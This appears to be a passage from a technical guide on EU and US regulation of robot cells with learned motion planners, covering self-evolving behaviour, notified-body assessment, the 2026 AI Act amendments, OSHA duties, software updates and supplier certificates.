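The Regulation has extra rules for control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. Such a system must not cause the machine to act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. These rules also apply outside safety functions, so a planner that keeps learning in the cell has to meet them even if the scanner alone protects the worker.

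In the example cell, the movement space can be the one the arm's safety-rated space limits enforce, once the integrator has allowed for overshoot.

The robot's task is harder to enforce than its space. A planner might learn to empty a bin faster by flicking parts over the rim onto the conveyor. The arm would stay within its space, but nobody defined throwing as part of the task. The integrator could define the task by conditions that a safety controller can check, such as which tool the arm carries and where the gripper may open.

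The Machinery Regulation also requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules if this could lead to a hazardous situation, including while the machine is learning. This agrees with the table in ISO/IEC TR 5469, which allows learning during operation only at usage level D.

Two kinds of record are also compulsory:

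| Record | Applies to | How long the data must last |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions and versions of safety software installed after sale | All control systems | Five years after installation |
| Data on safety-related decisions | Software-based safety systems in machines with self-evolving behaviour | One year after collection |

The Regulation doesn't specify which data on decisions to keep. Suppose a learned planner protects the worker and computes ten paths per second. Keeping 2 kilobytes about each path would take about 630 gigabytes a year, and keeping a depth image of 600 kilobytes with each would take about 190 terabytes. Recording only while the software detects a person would cut either total to about a sixtieth, since the worker is in the cell for 24 minutes a day. However, it would miss the most important cases, in which the software failed to detect the worker.

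### When an outside body has to assess the machine

For most machines, the manufacturer carries out the assessment, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark, which indicates that the product meets EU law. The manufacturer of the example cell is the integrator, or the owner if the owner builds the cell for its own use. The arm's maker supplies the arm as partly completed machinery, with a declaration of incorporation stating that nobody may put it into service until the finished machine conforms.

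Annex I of the Regulation lists the exceptions in two parts. For machines in Part A, a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the purpose, always has to be involved. Two of its six categories concern machine learning:

- separately sold safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and whose behaviour is wholly or partly "self-evolving"
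- machinery with embedded systems of this kind that nobody has sold separately, "in respect only of those systems"

In the second category, the notified body assesses the learned system and the integrator assesses the rest of the cell. The wording also excludes learned software that performs no safety function, so the first step is still to determine whether people rely on the planner for their safety.

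Part B includes devices that detect people and logic units that perform safety functions, such as the cell's scanner and safety controller. Their makers may assess them without a notified body only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The integrator doesn't have to repeat this assessment but should check that the devices' certificates cover the new rules. According to the April minutes, certificates issued under the Directive remain valid until they expire, but a maker may need a supplementary certificate for AI or cybersecurity.

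If a notified body is required, the manufacturer can choose among three procedures. In a type-examination, the body examines the documentation and a sample machine, and the manufacturer then builds others to the same design. Unit verification covers a single machine, which suits a one-off cell. Full quality assurance covers the manufacturer's system for design, production and testing, which suits a company that builds many different cells.

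A type-examination certificate lasts at most five years. A notified body that refuses one must give detailed reasons and tell the other notified bodies. The manufacturer must declare that it has not made the same application elsewhere, so it can't try several bodies at once to find the most lenient.

### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". Most learned planners are trained before sale and then run with fixed parameters, so whether many of them need a notified body depends on what the term means.

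Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that the Regulation covers pre-trained networks and reinforcement learning, even if the developers freeze the resulting model. In its view, what matters is what a system can do and how unpredictable it is, whenever the learning took place. A frozen network still responds to new patterns with behaviour that nobody programmed. Intertek also sells assurance services for AI, so it would gain from a broad reading.

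The criteria for Part A partly support Intertek's position. They include a lack of harmonised standards and uncertainty in risk assessment methods, and both apply to a frozen network that steers a robot arm around a worker.

The wording of the safety requirements suggests the opposite. The risk assessment has to include hazards that may arise from the "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour during its lifecycle, and a frozen planner does not evolve after sale. The rules on settings likewise refer to a learning phase of the machine itself. The EU's AI Act, passed a year later, covers systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", which clearly includes those that don't adapt, but the Machinery Regulation has no similar qualifier.

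The narrow reading fits the text better. Oddly, though, it would let an integrator who builds a frozen planner into the cell and relies on it to protect the worker assess the planner without a notified body, while the maker of an ordinary light curtain needs one unless harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements. The table compares the two readings.

| Learned software | If frozen models count | If they don't |
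|---|---|---|
| Person detector sold as a separate safety component | Notified body | Notified body, unless harmonised standards cover every requirement |
| Avoidance planner that the integrator builds into the cell | Notified body, for the planner only | Integrator |
| Planner behind independent safety functions | Integrator | Integrator |

The dispute therefore matters most in the second row. The maker of a separately sold detector will probably need a notified body on either reading, because harmonised standards for learned detection are lacking.

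The Commission has not settled the question. A group of experts is drafting a guide to the Regulation, with a subgroup on AI, and the April minutes describe the guide as "purely supportive and non-binding". Until a court rules, an integrator who relies on a frozen planner should ask a notified body to assess it. This may mean paying for an unnecessary assessment, but an integrator who skips it will have put an unlawful machine into service if the broad reading is right.

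### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

Annex I of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, lists product laws in two sections. The Act's requirements for high-risk AI apply directly to products under Section A, in addition to the product law. Most of those requirements do not apply directly to products under Section B, such as cars, and the EU writes comparable requirements into the product law instead.

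Machinery was in Section A until July 2026. ZVEI's *Q&A zur industriellen KI und Merger im AI Omnibus* (2026) argued for moving it, citing a Commission estimate of up to 319,000 euros in additional compliance costs. ZVEI said it wanted a single assessment procedure for industrial products, not weaker protection.

The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the law moved machinery to Section B and requires the Commission to bring the relevant AI Act requirements into the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. Those acts will apply from 2 August 2028. For about a year and a half before then, a learned safety function will have to meet the Machinery Regulation's rules on self-evolving behaviour but not the AI Act's more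 detailed requirements on matters such as training data and human oversight.

The amendments also narrow the definition of "safety component". An AI system now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI meant solely for automation, convenience or performance optimisation does not qualify, even inside a regulated machine. The planner that only searches for short paths to the parts is clearly outside the definition.

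The AI Act and functional safety standards use different tests for a safety function. Suppose a supplier sells a planner that "reduces unnecessary stops" by steering around people, and the owner then removes the monitoring function behind it. The supplier never intended the planner to protect anyone, so the planner as sold has no safety function under the AI Act's definition. But the worker now depends on it, and that dependence matters under IEC 61508 and the machinery standards. An integrator who classifies software by the supplier's description could miss a safety function that the cell has acquired in use.

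In May 2026, before the amendments, the Commission published draft guidelines on which AI systems are high-risk. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), of the law firm Taylor Wessing, note that the guidelines create no new obligations. The German car industry association VDA welcomed the Commission's clarification that AI in a regulated product is high-risk under this route only if it is relevant to safety and the product also needs third-party assessment. Under that rule, too, a planner would not be high-risk if independent safety functions guard against its errors.

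### The United States

ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 is the American version of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218. It is a voluntary standard from the automation association A3, and federal law has no equivalent of the presumption of conformity. An integrator usually follows it because the customer's contract requires it, or because a cell that fell short of it would be hard to defend after an accident.

The Occupational Safety and Health Act puts the main duty on employers. Its "general duty clause" requires them to keep the workplace free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA, which enforces the Act, has no specific regulation for industrial robots. It relies on this clause and on general rules, such as those on machine guarding and on isolating machines from their energy supply during servicing.

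To prove a violation of the general duty clause, OSHA must show that a hazard existed, that the employer or the industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause death or serious harm, and that a feasible way to reduce it was available. OSHA can use a voluntary standard as evidence that the industry knew of the hazard and had a remedy, for example when R15.06 calls for a protective stop at PL d and a cell has none. The standard is less useful for a learned planner that steers around people, because it has little guidance on how to judge the planner. The employer would have to justify relying on the planner in its own risk assessment.

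The rule on isolating energy normally requires a worker to disconnect and lock the power before climbing into the bin to repair the gripper, even if the planner can avoid people. Routine tasks that are part of production, such as refilling the bin, can be exempt if other measures protect the worker effectively. A scanner with a properly designed stop may be enough.

Electrical equipment in workplaces in the United States generally needs acceptance by a nationally recognised testing laboratory, such as UL, though custom-made equipment can qualify through the manufacturer's test data. These laboratories check mainly for shock and fire, so a label on the control cabinet does not show that the planner avoids people. Some states run their own workplace safety programmes, which must be at least as effective as the federal one.

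### The example cell with independent safety functions

In the first version, a learned planner directs the arm, and the scanner, the safety controller and the drive cut-off protect the worker. Under the Machinery Regulation, the integrator can assess this cell without a notified body, because no learned software performs a safety function and Annex I does not list robot cells. If a harmonised standard were lost, the integrator would need a longer argument but still no outside assessor.

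The technical file contains the risk assessment, the drawings, the standards applied, the calculations and test results, and the instructions. It needs the evidence for PL d, including the PFH total and the measured stopping distances. The main thing the integrator has to show about the planner is that its worst command harms nobody. The integrator has to keep the file for at least ten years.

For sensor-fed or autonomous machines whose safety-related operations depend on sensor data, the Regulation also requires, where appropriate, a description of the system's capabilities and limits and of how its makers developed and tested it. This requirement is easy to overlook. It can apply to an ordinary scanner as well as a neural network, though most of the scanner's description should be available in its manual.

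In the United States, the employer would need much the same evidence, but not the declaration or the CE mark. The integrator's European file would cover most of the risk assessment that OSHA's Technical Manual calls for.

### The example cell that relies on the planner

In the second version, only the planner keeps the arm away from the worker. If the planner counts as self-evolving, a notified body has to assess it. The body would examine whether the planner meets the law's requirements and test it, or have someone else test it.

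The integrator's file has to include the planner's specification, training data, development process and tests, and the reasons for believing that dangerous failures occur less than once in a million hours. The file for the first version could leave all of this out. An authority can also demand the source code or programming logic of safety-related software if it needs this to check compliance. For a neural policy, the integrator should keep the exact learned parameters and the training records.

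No harmonised standard specifies how much evidence is enough for the notified body, so the integrator should agree on acceptance criteria with the body before collecting data. Otherwise, the integrator might run 50,000 hours of tests and then learn that the body expected 3 million. An American employer faces the same technical problem but can start using the cell without anyone's approval, and may not have to defend the evidence until after an injury.

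### What a software update triggers

Under the Machinery Regulation, a change to a machine already in use is a "substantial modification" only if all of the following are true:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It makes new guards or protective devices necessary, in a way that requires changes to the existing safety control system, or it makes extra measures for stability or mechanical strength necessary.

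Anyone who makes such a modification in the course of business takes on the manufacturer's obligations for the affected machine, including a new assessment.

| Change | Planner behind independent safety functions | Planner relied on |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier retrains the planner | Integrator checks that the worst command is still harmless | New evidence for the avoidance function; with a type-examination certificate, the notified body must approve changes that may affect conformity |
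| The owner doubles the arm's speed | Larger scanner field; a substantial modification if the cell needs another protective device | New evidence for the avoidance function at the higher speed |
| The planner keeps learning in the cell | Possible within the defined task and movement space | Not allowed where the learning could lead to a hazardous situation |
| The owner removes the scanner and relies on the planner | Probably a substantial modification, which makes the owner the manufacturer | Not applicable |

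Approval by a notified body could become a heavy burden if the planner changes often. If a supplier retrained it every month and each new version could affect safety, the manufacturer would need about 60 more approvals over a five-year certificate. Fewer, larger updates would reduce that number. The manufacturer can also describe planned updates in the original assessment so that they don't count as substantial modifications, but the notified body still has to accept the evidence for each version that may affect conformity.

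Read literally, the third condition in the definition excludes some changes that increase risk. Suppose the owner retrains the relied-on planner with recordings from the cell, and the arm starts to pass closer to the worker. If the owner can fix this by reinstalling the old version, the change doesn't make a new guard necessary, so on that reading it is not a substantial modification. The owner is still responsible as an employer, because European law separately requires employers to provide safe work equipment. American law reaches a similar result more directly, since the general duty clause applies every day the cell runs, whatever caused the hazard.

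### Reading a supplier's certificate

A supplier may offer a certificate in place of much of this evidence. An EU type-examination certificate must list the machine or component, the standards or other specifications applied, the expiry date and any conditions. Testing companies such as TÜV Rheinland and UL also issue voluntary certificates showing that a product meets IEC 61508, but these don't replace a type-examination where the law requires one.

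When a system includes a learned component, the integrator has to find out which part of the system the certificate covers. A "SIL 2" computer may run a neural network that nobody has assessed, and a PL d camera may use conventional software to check its own images while a separate, uncertified network recognises people. The certificate is useful for the avoidance function only if it states that function, its level, the version of the network and the conditions under which the result holds. If those conditions are limited to upright adults in good light, the certificate is not evidence that the function works for a worker bent over a deep bin.
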